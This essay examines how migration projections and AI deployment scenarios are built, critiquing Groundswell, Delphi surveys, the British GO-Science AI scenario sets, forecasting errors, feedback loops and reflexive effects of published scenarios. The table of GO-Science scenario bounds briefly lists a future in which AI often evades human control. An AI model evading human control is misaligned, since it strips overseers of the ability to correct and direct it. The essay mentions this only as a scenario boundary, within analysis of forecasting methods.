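The model covers slow changes in water, crops and sea level, and leaves out storms and floods unless they affect water or harvests over several years. Clement and colleagues argue that people who flee a sudden disaster usually return, while a long decline in harvests is more likely to make people leave for good. They call their results a "lower-bound estimate" because the model omits many other effects of climate change.

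Some of their assumptions push the numbers up, however, so the total could be too high or too low. The crop and water models hold technology and management at 2005 levels, so farmers never adapt. The modellers also treat all coastal land within 2 metres of sea level as uninhabitable by 2050 under high emissions, and within 1 metre under low emissions. The projections they use put sea-level rise in that year at about 25 centimetres under high emissions and 22 centimetres under low emissions. The rest of each threshold is an allowance for storm surges, and they chose whole metres partly because smaller steps would hardly register on their grid. Some of the apparent benefit of cutting emissions therefore comes from rounding.

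Another criticism is that the model infers movement from changes in population instead of observing it. The modellers tested it by fitting it to half the cells in Mexico and Ethiopia for 2000–2010 and predicting the other half. Adding climate effects lowered the average error from 12.8% to 11.3% in Mexico and from 17.3% to 15.4% in Ethiopia. This suggests that water and crops matter, but the remaining error is several times larger than the share of people whom the model counts as climate migrants. That comparison slightly overstates the problem, because errors in individual cells partly cancel across a country. But the test covers only one decade, so it does not show whether the relationship will hold until 2050. A better test would fit the model to data up to 2010 and predict the results of the censuses taken around 2020.

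The underlying data are coarse, too. In the least developed countries, the average census area covers about 3,500 square kilometres, or 18 of the model's cells. The modellers also applied results from Morocco to all of North Africa and from the Kyrgyz Republic to all of Central Asia.

Two of the three scenarios use RCP8.5, the disputed high-end climate pathway. Clement and colleagues defend it as realistic until 2050 and argue that the differences between scenarios matter more than the totals. The claim that it is realistic looks weaker now that the designers of the 2026 climate scenarios have judged RCP8.5's successor implausible. Focusing on differences doesn't help much, because if the high case is too high, its difference from the low case is also too large.

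Journalists have quoted the top of the range as a forecast. Parker (2018), in *143 Million People May Soon Become Climate Migrants*, wrote that climate change "will transform more than 143 million people" into migrants, though she later called this a worst case. Carbon Brief's *Expect tens of millions of internal climate migrants by 2050* gave the average for the worst-case scenario, 117 million, and a range of 31 to 72 million for the climate-friendly one. Voegele says the 2021 projection is "not cast in stone", but the World Bank's *Climate Change Could Force 216 Million People to Migrate* (2021) put the highest number in its headline. State of the Planet (2021), a Columbia University site, gave a range but put the bottom at 48 million instead of 44 million.

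### The earlier figure of 200 million

The figure of 216 million is close to an older and much less careful estimate. In 1993 the environmentalist Norman Myers estimated that there would be 150 million "environmental refugees" by 2050. He roughly counted people in places exposed to rising seas, such as parts of Bangladesh and Egypt, and added 50 million for food shortages. In 1995 he raised the total to 200 million. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, both repeated that total, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Climate Change and Migration*.

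The International Migration Institute's *Climate refugees* recounts a related warning from the UN Environment Programme, which said in 2005 that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010 and published a map of where they would come from. That year passed without any sign of them. On BBC Radio 4's *More or Less* (2013), a critic objected that Myers had worked out which areas a higher sea would flood and assumed that everyone there would have to move. According to Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants*, Myers replied that he had interviewed governments and scientists and visited refugee camps, and that the number was "very cautious".

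Hannah Smith of the Climate Outreach and Information Network told Carbon Brief that most specialists had long regarded such numbers as educated guesses at best. She also defended Myers against critics who had noted that populations were growing in the places on the map, since a population can grow while many people leave. Groundswell's comparison of two runs deals with this problem, and so improves on counting everyone at risk.

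The Migration Policy Institute's *One Billion Climate Migrants?* notes that the 200 million figure still circulates, while other estimates go as low as a few million. Myers roughly counted everyone whom climate change might uproot, whether or not they left their countries. Groundswell's 216 million covers only net movement within countries, so it doesn't confirm his figure. Such large numbers may have practical effects, since New Internationalist reports that border security budgets have grown in response to talk of a climate migration crisis. More border guards would do nothing for people who move within their own countries, such as a Bangladeshi farmer who moves to Dhaka.

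### Asking experts about the EU in 2030

*Assessing Immigration Scenarios for the European Union in 2030* (Acostamadiedo, Sohst and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the International Organization for Migration and a Dutch demographic institute, condenses seven existing scenario studies into four scenarios. The scenarios differ in whether countries cooperate or act alone and in whether incomes in poorer regions catch up with Europe's.

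They then ran a *Delphi survey*, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. They invited 1,656 people in late 2019, of whom 178 answered the first round and 145 the second. The analysis used answers from the 110 who had at least five years' experience and knowledge of European migration. The table shows their average answers.

| Scenario | Probability | Total immigration in 2030 | Labour immigration compared with 2009–2018 | Irregular border crossings compared with 2009–2018 |
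|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes converge, countries act alone | 28.5% | 2.35 million | +39% | −38% |
| Incomes converge, countries cooperate | 19% | 2.68 million | +92% | −53% |
| Incomes diverge, countries act alone | 27.5% | 2.43 million | +30% | +22% |
| Incomes diverge, countries cooperate | 25% | 2.79 million | +59% | +16% |

Average forecasts of total immigration differ by at most 0.44 million between scenarios, but the experts disagreed far more within each scenario. A quarter of them expected about 1.8 million arrivals or fewer, and another quarter expected at least 3.1 million. That 1.3 million gap is about three times the largest difference between scenarios, so the forecasts depended more on the expert than on the scenario. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked economists about AI and growth.

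The experts rated their confidence in their estimates at 41 out of 100 on average. Only one in ten changed an estimate after seeing the group's answers. Scholars and practitioners gave similar estimates, as did people with more and less experience.

Sohst and colleagues later used the same data to test whether experts agree more when given more context. They expected more agreement about specific kinds of migration, such as asylum or skilled work, than about the total, and more agreement about irregular migration in a cooperative world with smaller income gaps. Neither kind of context reduced the disagreement or raised the experts' confidence. The researchers caution against using Delphi surveys to predict immigration and suggest trying prediction markets. The experts were volunteers, so another group might give different averages, but a broader group probably wouldn't agree more.

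The second round ended weeks before the Covid-19 pandemic closed borders across Europe. The two drivers would not have prompted anyone to consider a pandemic or a major war next to the EU. Acostamadiedo and colleagues conclude that scenarios are valuable for the discussion they start rather than for their numbers. The numbers may also be useful, since a ministry could check whether its reception system would cope with both 1.8 million and 3.1 million arrivals, as long as it remembered that half the experts' estimates lay outside that range.

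### QuantMig and rare events

The EU-funded project QuantMig looked for a better way to build migration scenarios. Its study of migration to Europe from the Middle East and North Africa confirmed "the problems with driver-based scenarios", according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. A projected income gap is of little use to experts who can't say how much income gaps affect migration.

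The team therefore also modelled rare surges in migration. IIASA's *Scenarios for proactive measures and inclusive policies on migration in Europe* describes versions in which the surge persists and versions in which it fades. Planners can use these scenarios to study a surge's effects without first explaining its cause. The modelled surges had no lasting effect on population ageing or the labour force, CORDIS reports, and even several years of high migration had only a small effect on the labour force of the main destination countries in north-western Europe. For example, 200,000 extra workers would add only 0.5% to a labour force of 40 million. A single surge can still overwhelm reception centres, so the finding is more useful to a pensions ministry than to a border agency.

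QuantMig matches its methods to how far ahead a government is looking. Vono de Vilhena and Bijak (2021) describe tools ranging from early warnings to long-term scenarios. An early warning can help an asylum office find beds for next month, but a scenario for 2060 would not help with that. Newer work still uses scenarios, including a set on migration from Africa to Europe by the EU-funded PACES project, announced in the International Institute of Social Studies' *New report explores future Africa–Europe migration scenarios*.

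### How far AI deployment resembles migration

AI deployment, like migration, depends on people, firms and states that may react to a projection. A firm may adopt AI agents sooner if it reads that its rivals will soon use them, and a regulator may restrict the agents if it reads about the harm they could do. AI researchers also lack an agreed theory of deployment, and AI companies hold much of the best data on how AI is used.

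Like Groundswell, Karger and colleagues subtracted one scenario from another. They compared rapid AI progress with slow progress and estimated that AI would reduce the number of American jobs by about 10 million by 2050. As with the "migrants" from City A, that total could include people who never started work as well as people whom AI displaced. A government planning retraining courses would need to know how many belong to each group, because someone who never had a job needs different help from a dismissed accountant.

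AI capabilities change much faster than migration. Groundswell projects migration in ten-year steps, and even its highest total is only about 3% of the population by 2050. METR's time horizon for AI systems doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean 33 doublings in one Groundswell step. Groundswell also tried to calibrate its model on two decades of stable behaviour, which no AI forecaster can do.

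Migration also depends on far more decision makers than the development of leading AI models does. If a million households each have a 3% chance of moving and decide independently, about 30,000 will move, give or take a few hundred. The average is a poor guide when only a few decisions matter. For example, if three AI companies each independently have a 50% chance of releasing a dangerous model, there is a one-in-eight chance that none will and a one-in-eight chance that all three will. Real households are less predictable than those in the example, because a war or a border closure affects many of them at once. The contrast is also weaker for AI adoption, which involves millions of firms and users. Migration research is therefore a better model for projecting how widely people will use AI than for projecting what the leading companies will build.

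Migration researchers can also check their totals, because people can't be copied and everyone who arrives in one place has left another. This check doesn't work for AI deployment, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model in several countries at once, or switch them all off overnight. QuantMig's finding that short surges fade doesn't carry over to open-weight models either, because a single release could have effects that last for years.

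## Where AI scenario projections break down

Groundswell's scenarios could stay in use for years because populations change slowly, but AI scenarios go out of date much faster. Britain's GO-Science wrote its first set quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. It replaced the set 14 months later, more than three years before the date the scenarios describe.

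### Boundaries that move

Several of the extremes that GO-Science considered plausible for 2030 moved between the two editions.

| End of the axis | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capability | AI only responds to prompts, under human oversight | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones |
| Highest capability | An early artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
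| Lowest use | Businesses develop few attractive AI products | Individuals and businesses use AI regularly, mainly in certain sectors |
| Lowest safety | Safety work lags, and models make biased decisions or produce harmful content | AI often evades human control, and severe misuse is widespread |
| Highest cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules, with less conflict | Rivalry and militarisation continue, but countries agree on shared standards |

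By 2026, AI agents had passed the lower bound for capability in the 2023 scenarios, so a department that used those scenarios to prepare for disappointing progress was preparing for something that could no longer happen. The revision lowered the upper bound for cooperation, so it was more than a general shift towards faster progress.

Scores from the two editions aren't comparable because the scale changed. The annex to the 2026 edition matches each old scenario with its closest successor.

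| 2023 scenario | Capability, use | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability, adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1, 2 | Slow Burn | 1, 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3, 3 | Open Frontier | 1, 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4, 3 | Transformation Economy | 3, 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5, 5 | Take-Off | 5, 4 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5, 2 | Merged into Take-Off | 5, 4 |

The workforce scenario's capability score fell from 4 to 3, even though its AI improved from capable but narrow systems to systems that match an average person at most cognitive tasks.

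The last row matters more for safety planning. Until 2026, the British set included a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, that combined the highest capability score with low use. GO-Science merged it with another scenario because the two overlapped, not because it had ruled the scenario out as inconsistent. The merger removed that combination, so the updated set covers fewer kinds of future.

The Government Office for Science warned in the first edition that parts of it might soon become dated. When it reviewed the five critical uncertainties for the new edition, however, it kept them broadly the same. Planners could therefore keep a list of uncertainties for several years while checking the ranges every few months. They would have to repeat any test that relied on a range that had changed.

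### Forecasts that were too slow

AI progress exceeded many estimates, including the old lower bound. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

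| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
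| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by the same amount each year, but low scores tend to grow exponentially. A score of 2% that gains two points a year reaches 10% after four years, while one that doubles every year reaches 32%.

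The comparison is limited because Todd graded himself, his earliest estimates weren't formal forecasts, and most of the measures test abilities that computers can check. The errors also share a cause, since a single acceleration would make all the forecasts look too slow. Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. The range for capability therefore needs to be raised, but not the range for every driver, because these results give no reason to expect large economic effects sooner.

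Todd's central estimates were too low, but it is harder to establish whether his ranges were too. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals and the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. The size of the misses is more worrying than their number, because FrontierMath scores reached almost three times his central estimate three months before the forecast date.

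The OECD's fastest curve may also have been too low. AI 2027 projected faster change overall than occurred, but even it put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The new British lower bound for 2030, in which AI supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own, is already in doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. The bound may still hold for biology or materials science, where nobody can check an idea by computer alone. In every scenario, GO-Science expects AI to beat experts in fields where answers can be checked, but it names mathematics among those fields only in scenarios where progress doesn't slow.

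### When an outcome becomes a driver

A scenario set usually treats drivers as inputs and capability as something they produce. If AI does AI research, this year's capability also affects how fast research goes next year. Two lines show the problem:

research speed this year = 1 + f × progress so far

progress by next year = progress so far + research speed this year

Progress starts at zero in 2026, and one unit is a year's progress at the 2026 rate. The table compares two fixed speeds against a feedback strength (f) of 0.5, with and without a limit on research speed.

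| Assumption | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays at 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Speed stays at 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Feedback of 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 13.2 |
| Feedback of 0.5, but speed can't exceed 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

A fixed speed of 2 and a feedback of 0.5 give nearly the same result for 2030, so a set of scenarios that describes only that year would treat them as one, even though they call for different plans. Progress on the feedback path would be well behind the fixed-speed path in 2028, so an official who checked then might relax, but it would be far ahead by 2031.

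Fixed driver values also become inaccurate as a scenario unfolds. CFG asks whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and allows only one answer per scenario. On the feedback path, the research speed multiplier is 1.5 in 2027, 2.25 in 2028 and 3.4 in 2029, so the answer changes from no to yes in 2029.

Scenario writers can fix a rule for how past progress affects the speed of AI development, instead of fixing the speed itself. The projection then depends on f, the amount each unit of past progress adds to the next year's progress. AI 2027 lets each period's capability set the pace of the next, and GATE does something similar for investment. This makes a scenario consistent, but the effect of a small error in f grows quickly. Raising f from 0.4 to 0.6 increases total progress from 7.1 to 9.3 units by 2030, but from 49 to 113 by 2035.

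Researchers also disagree about whether the feedback has a limit. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, which holds that hardware, data or a shortage of new ideas will limit progress however much research AI does. In the table, the limited and unlimited paths are identical until 2028, so data from before then can't settle the dispute. A rising share of automated research would also be ambiguous evidence, because companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace.

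Measuring f is hard, partly because people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust estimates of f based on staff surveys.

### Agreement among people who use the same data

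The similar range covered by several scenario sets offers planners limited reassurance, because the people who wrote them advised one another. CFG consulted people who wrote AI 2027 and the OECD paper. The OECD paper drew on the people behind the International AI Safety Report and then contributed to that report's 2026 edition. The Government Office for Science thanks Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on its new set. Sarma and colleagues thank Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. Several of the sets also rely on METR's time horizons.

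Statisticians can estimate how much such overlap matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, five scenario sets are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of further sets could bring the total above 2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be small when the sets share both data and advisers.

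Published scenarios can also influence the experts whom scenario writers consult. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked participants how AI 2027 compared with their expectations, and described it to those who didn't know it, before asking about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors at an increasing pace. Asking everyone about the same scenario makes their answers easier to compare, but an expert who agrees with AI 2027 after hearing a summary of it provides little independent support for it.

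For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues probably overstate how much the agreement between forecasting methods strengthens the evidence for earlier artificial general intelligence. They treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods that all point to earlier dates. But the people who answer surveys and trade on prediction markets read about the same AI models and benchmarks, so their forecasts aren't fully independent.

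It is reasonable for scenario teams to share some data, because few people study these questions full time and a team that avoided METR's data to stay independent would probably have worse data. The Government Office for Science says that METR is only one of its many sources and that its advanced scenarios don't simply extend METR's trend. A team could show how much its scenarios depend on that trend by rebuilding them without it. Sarma and colleagues also propose bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and econometricians, who may at least make different errors.

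### Projections that change the future

Reflexivity is the effect of a published projection on the events it describes. A warning can prevent the harm it describes. Suppose the chance of a serious AI incident would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to remove 5 points of risk:

actual chance = 60% − 0.5 × published chance.

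Suppose a forecast that harm has a 60% chance of occurring prompts precautions that lower the actual chance to 30%. The forecast then looks alarmist afterwards. Only a forecast of 40% would turn out to be accurate, but it would leave the risk 10 points higher than the 60% forecast does. A conditional forecast avoids this conflict between accuracy and reducing risk. "The chance is 60% if nobody takes further precautions" can prompt the same precautions and remains true after people take them.

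Publishing a scenario can also speed up the changes it describes. Suppose 20% of motor insurers would adopt AI agents if nobody published a projection, but every 10 percentage points in a published projection lead another 5% of insurers to adopt them for fear of falling behind. A projection of 20% would then result in 30% adoption, while a projection of 40% would result in 40%. The 40% projection would be accurate, but that would not show that the forecasters understood the insurance market, because publishing it helped cause the result.

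Prevented harms are hard to document because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. There is better evidence that a story can lead people toward the outcome it describes, although some headlines overstated how clear the best-known case is.

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and its co-author Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes its central spiral, in which companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. In the scenario, US unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls 38%. Citrini labelled the piece "a scenario, not a prediction".

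Share prices fell sharply the next day. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* (Vlastelica and Ford) reports that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone lost at least 6%. Uber, Mastercard and Visa, which the scenario also named, lost at least 4%. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman thinks the essay, which contained no news, may have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests the fall may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

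Investors had other reasons to sell. IBM's 13% fall, its worst since 2000, followed an Anthropic post the same day about using AI to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The writer Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies in the software industry. Krugman mentions new tariffs and the threat of war with Iran. Software shares had also been falling for months. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reports that the US software index was down 24% since the start of the year. The Bank for International Settlements reports that worries about AI spending and disruption were already hurting expensive technology stocks in late 2025.

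*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines share returns over the three trading days centred on 24 February. Prices fell most at companies whose revenue depended on modernisation staying slow, which fits the COBOL post better than Citrini's story. But the result is exploratory, and the window includes Monday 23 February, when investors were reacting to both.

The losses at the companies Citrini named are better evidence that the scenario affected share prices, since food delivery has little to do with COBOL. A stronger test would compare those losses with share-price changes at similar companies the essay didn't name. The scenario probably moved some share prices, but nobody has yet shown by how much or for how long.

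The claim that the essay brought its crisis closer needs further support. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that mass automation would raise the price of computing power until people became cheaper for some tasks, which would slow the spiral. It also noted that job adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Krugman argued that productivity gains would lower prices and leave other consumers with more to spend. Fear among investors could even reduce the danger, because lenders who become wary of software companies early will make fewer bad loans to them.

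### Mistaking the middle scenario for the likely one

Readers often assume that the middle scenario in a set is the most likely. Its position alone is enough to mislead them when the scenarios run from slow to fast and have no stated probabilities. Readers can also mistake an extreme scenario for the likely case, as many did with RCP8.5 and Groundswell's 216 million, but a misleading label or headline encouraged those mistakes.

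Whether a scenario falls in the middle of a range depends on where its writers put the ends. In 2023, GO-Science gave its "Wild West" scenario, which had moderately capable AI, the middle capability score of 3. Three years later, it gave that scenario's successor the lowest score to show that it represented a slowdown. An official who planned for the middle scenario in 2023 would have been planning for what the same office later called a slowdown.

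A middle scenario can also describe a future that nobody expects. Suppose the time horizon is equally likely to double every seven months or every four. After 28 months it will have grown 16-fold or 128-fold. A scenario halfway between them, with five and a half doublings, gives 45-fold growth, which matches neither trend. Todd made this mistake when he placed his forecasts between the slow and fast trends.

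The Government Office for Science could defend its middle path as a continuation of current trends, which is often a sensible starting point. But that path depends on which trend is chosen, and METR's data since 2023 give a much faster one than its full series. The British scenarios do reduce the temptation to default to the middle, because readers who take the middle path still have to choose between stable employment and a recession-level rise in unemployment.

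### Missing calibration and independent checks

Probabilities would make the middle scenario less misleading, but only if the forecasters have a good record. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, meaning whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. They also find too little independent validation of the most influential models, too little real-time information about what AI can do, and too few benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming.

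Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many results. If someone's 80% intervals contain the answer only 60% of the time, about 30 of 50 independent forecasts would be right instead of the expected 40, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. Five forecasts, as in Todd's case, are too few to tell poor calibration from chance. Questions about 2030 won't resolve in time to help, so Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

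AI can now supply forecasts cheaply. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Scenario users depend on conditional forecasts, but nobody can score one if its scenario doesn't occur.

Sarma and colleagues want the models behind the scenarios to receive the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic models do. Outsiders would challenge the main assumptions, publish how the results change when inputs change, and compare predictions with outcomes. These outsiders would have to be independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict, which is difficult while AI companies hold the best data on automated research and have an interest in emphasising AI's contribution. titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timeline model shows that such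 checks can work, but it came after publication and depended on one outsider's initiative.

### Judging scenarios by the decisions they improve

Defenders of scenarios can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that scenarios should be judged by whether they lead to better decisions. A scenario can help people prepare without predicting events correctly, just as a fire drill can help without predicting where a fire will start.

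This reply works better for some of the failures than for others. Testing a plan against a scenario can improve the plan even if the scenario never happens or other teams use it too, but not if events have already passed the scenario's bounds.

The published evidence falls well short of this test. In the British health department's case study, officials adapted three scenarios, interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, and analysed the transcripts. They asked whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what risks and opportunities each one held for health and care. The case study doesn't name any plan that the department changed as a result, so it isn't evidence that the scenarios improved a decision.

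Even a changed plan might be no better than the original. To tell whether scenarios improved it, we would need to know what the same officials would have done with equal time and no scenarios. A government could test this by giving 40 policy teams the same problem and having a randomly chosen half use the scenarios while the rest spent the same hours on current evidence. Assessors who didn't know which teams had used the scenarios would then score the plans against futures that neither group had seen, since scoring them against the scenarios themselves would give the teams that used them an unfair advantage.

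If scores typically varied by about 10 points between teams, a trial of this size would probably detect a nine-point improvement but miss a three-point one. Its results would also depend on what the assessors thought might happen. The government could reduce that dependence by keeping all 40 plans and scoring them again in 2030 against what actually happened. A reckless plan could still score well by luck against a single real outcome, so the trial would need to cover several unrelated policies before anyone could credit the scenarios with an improvement.
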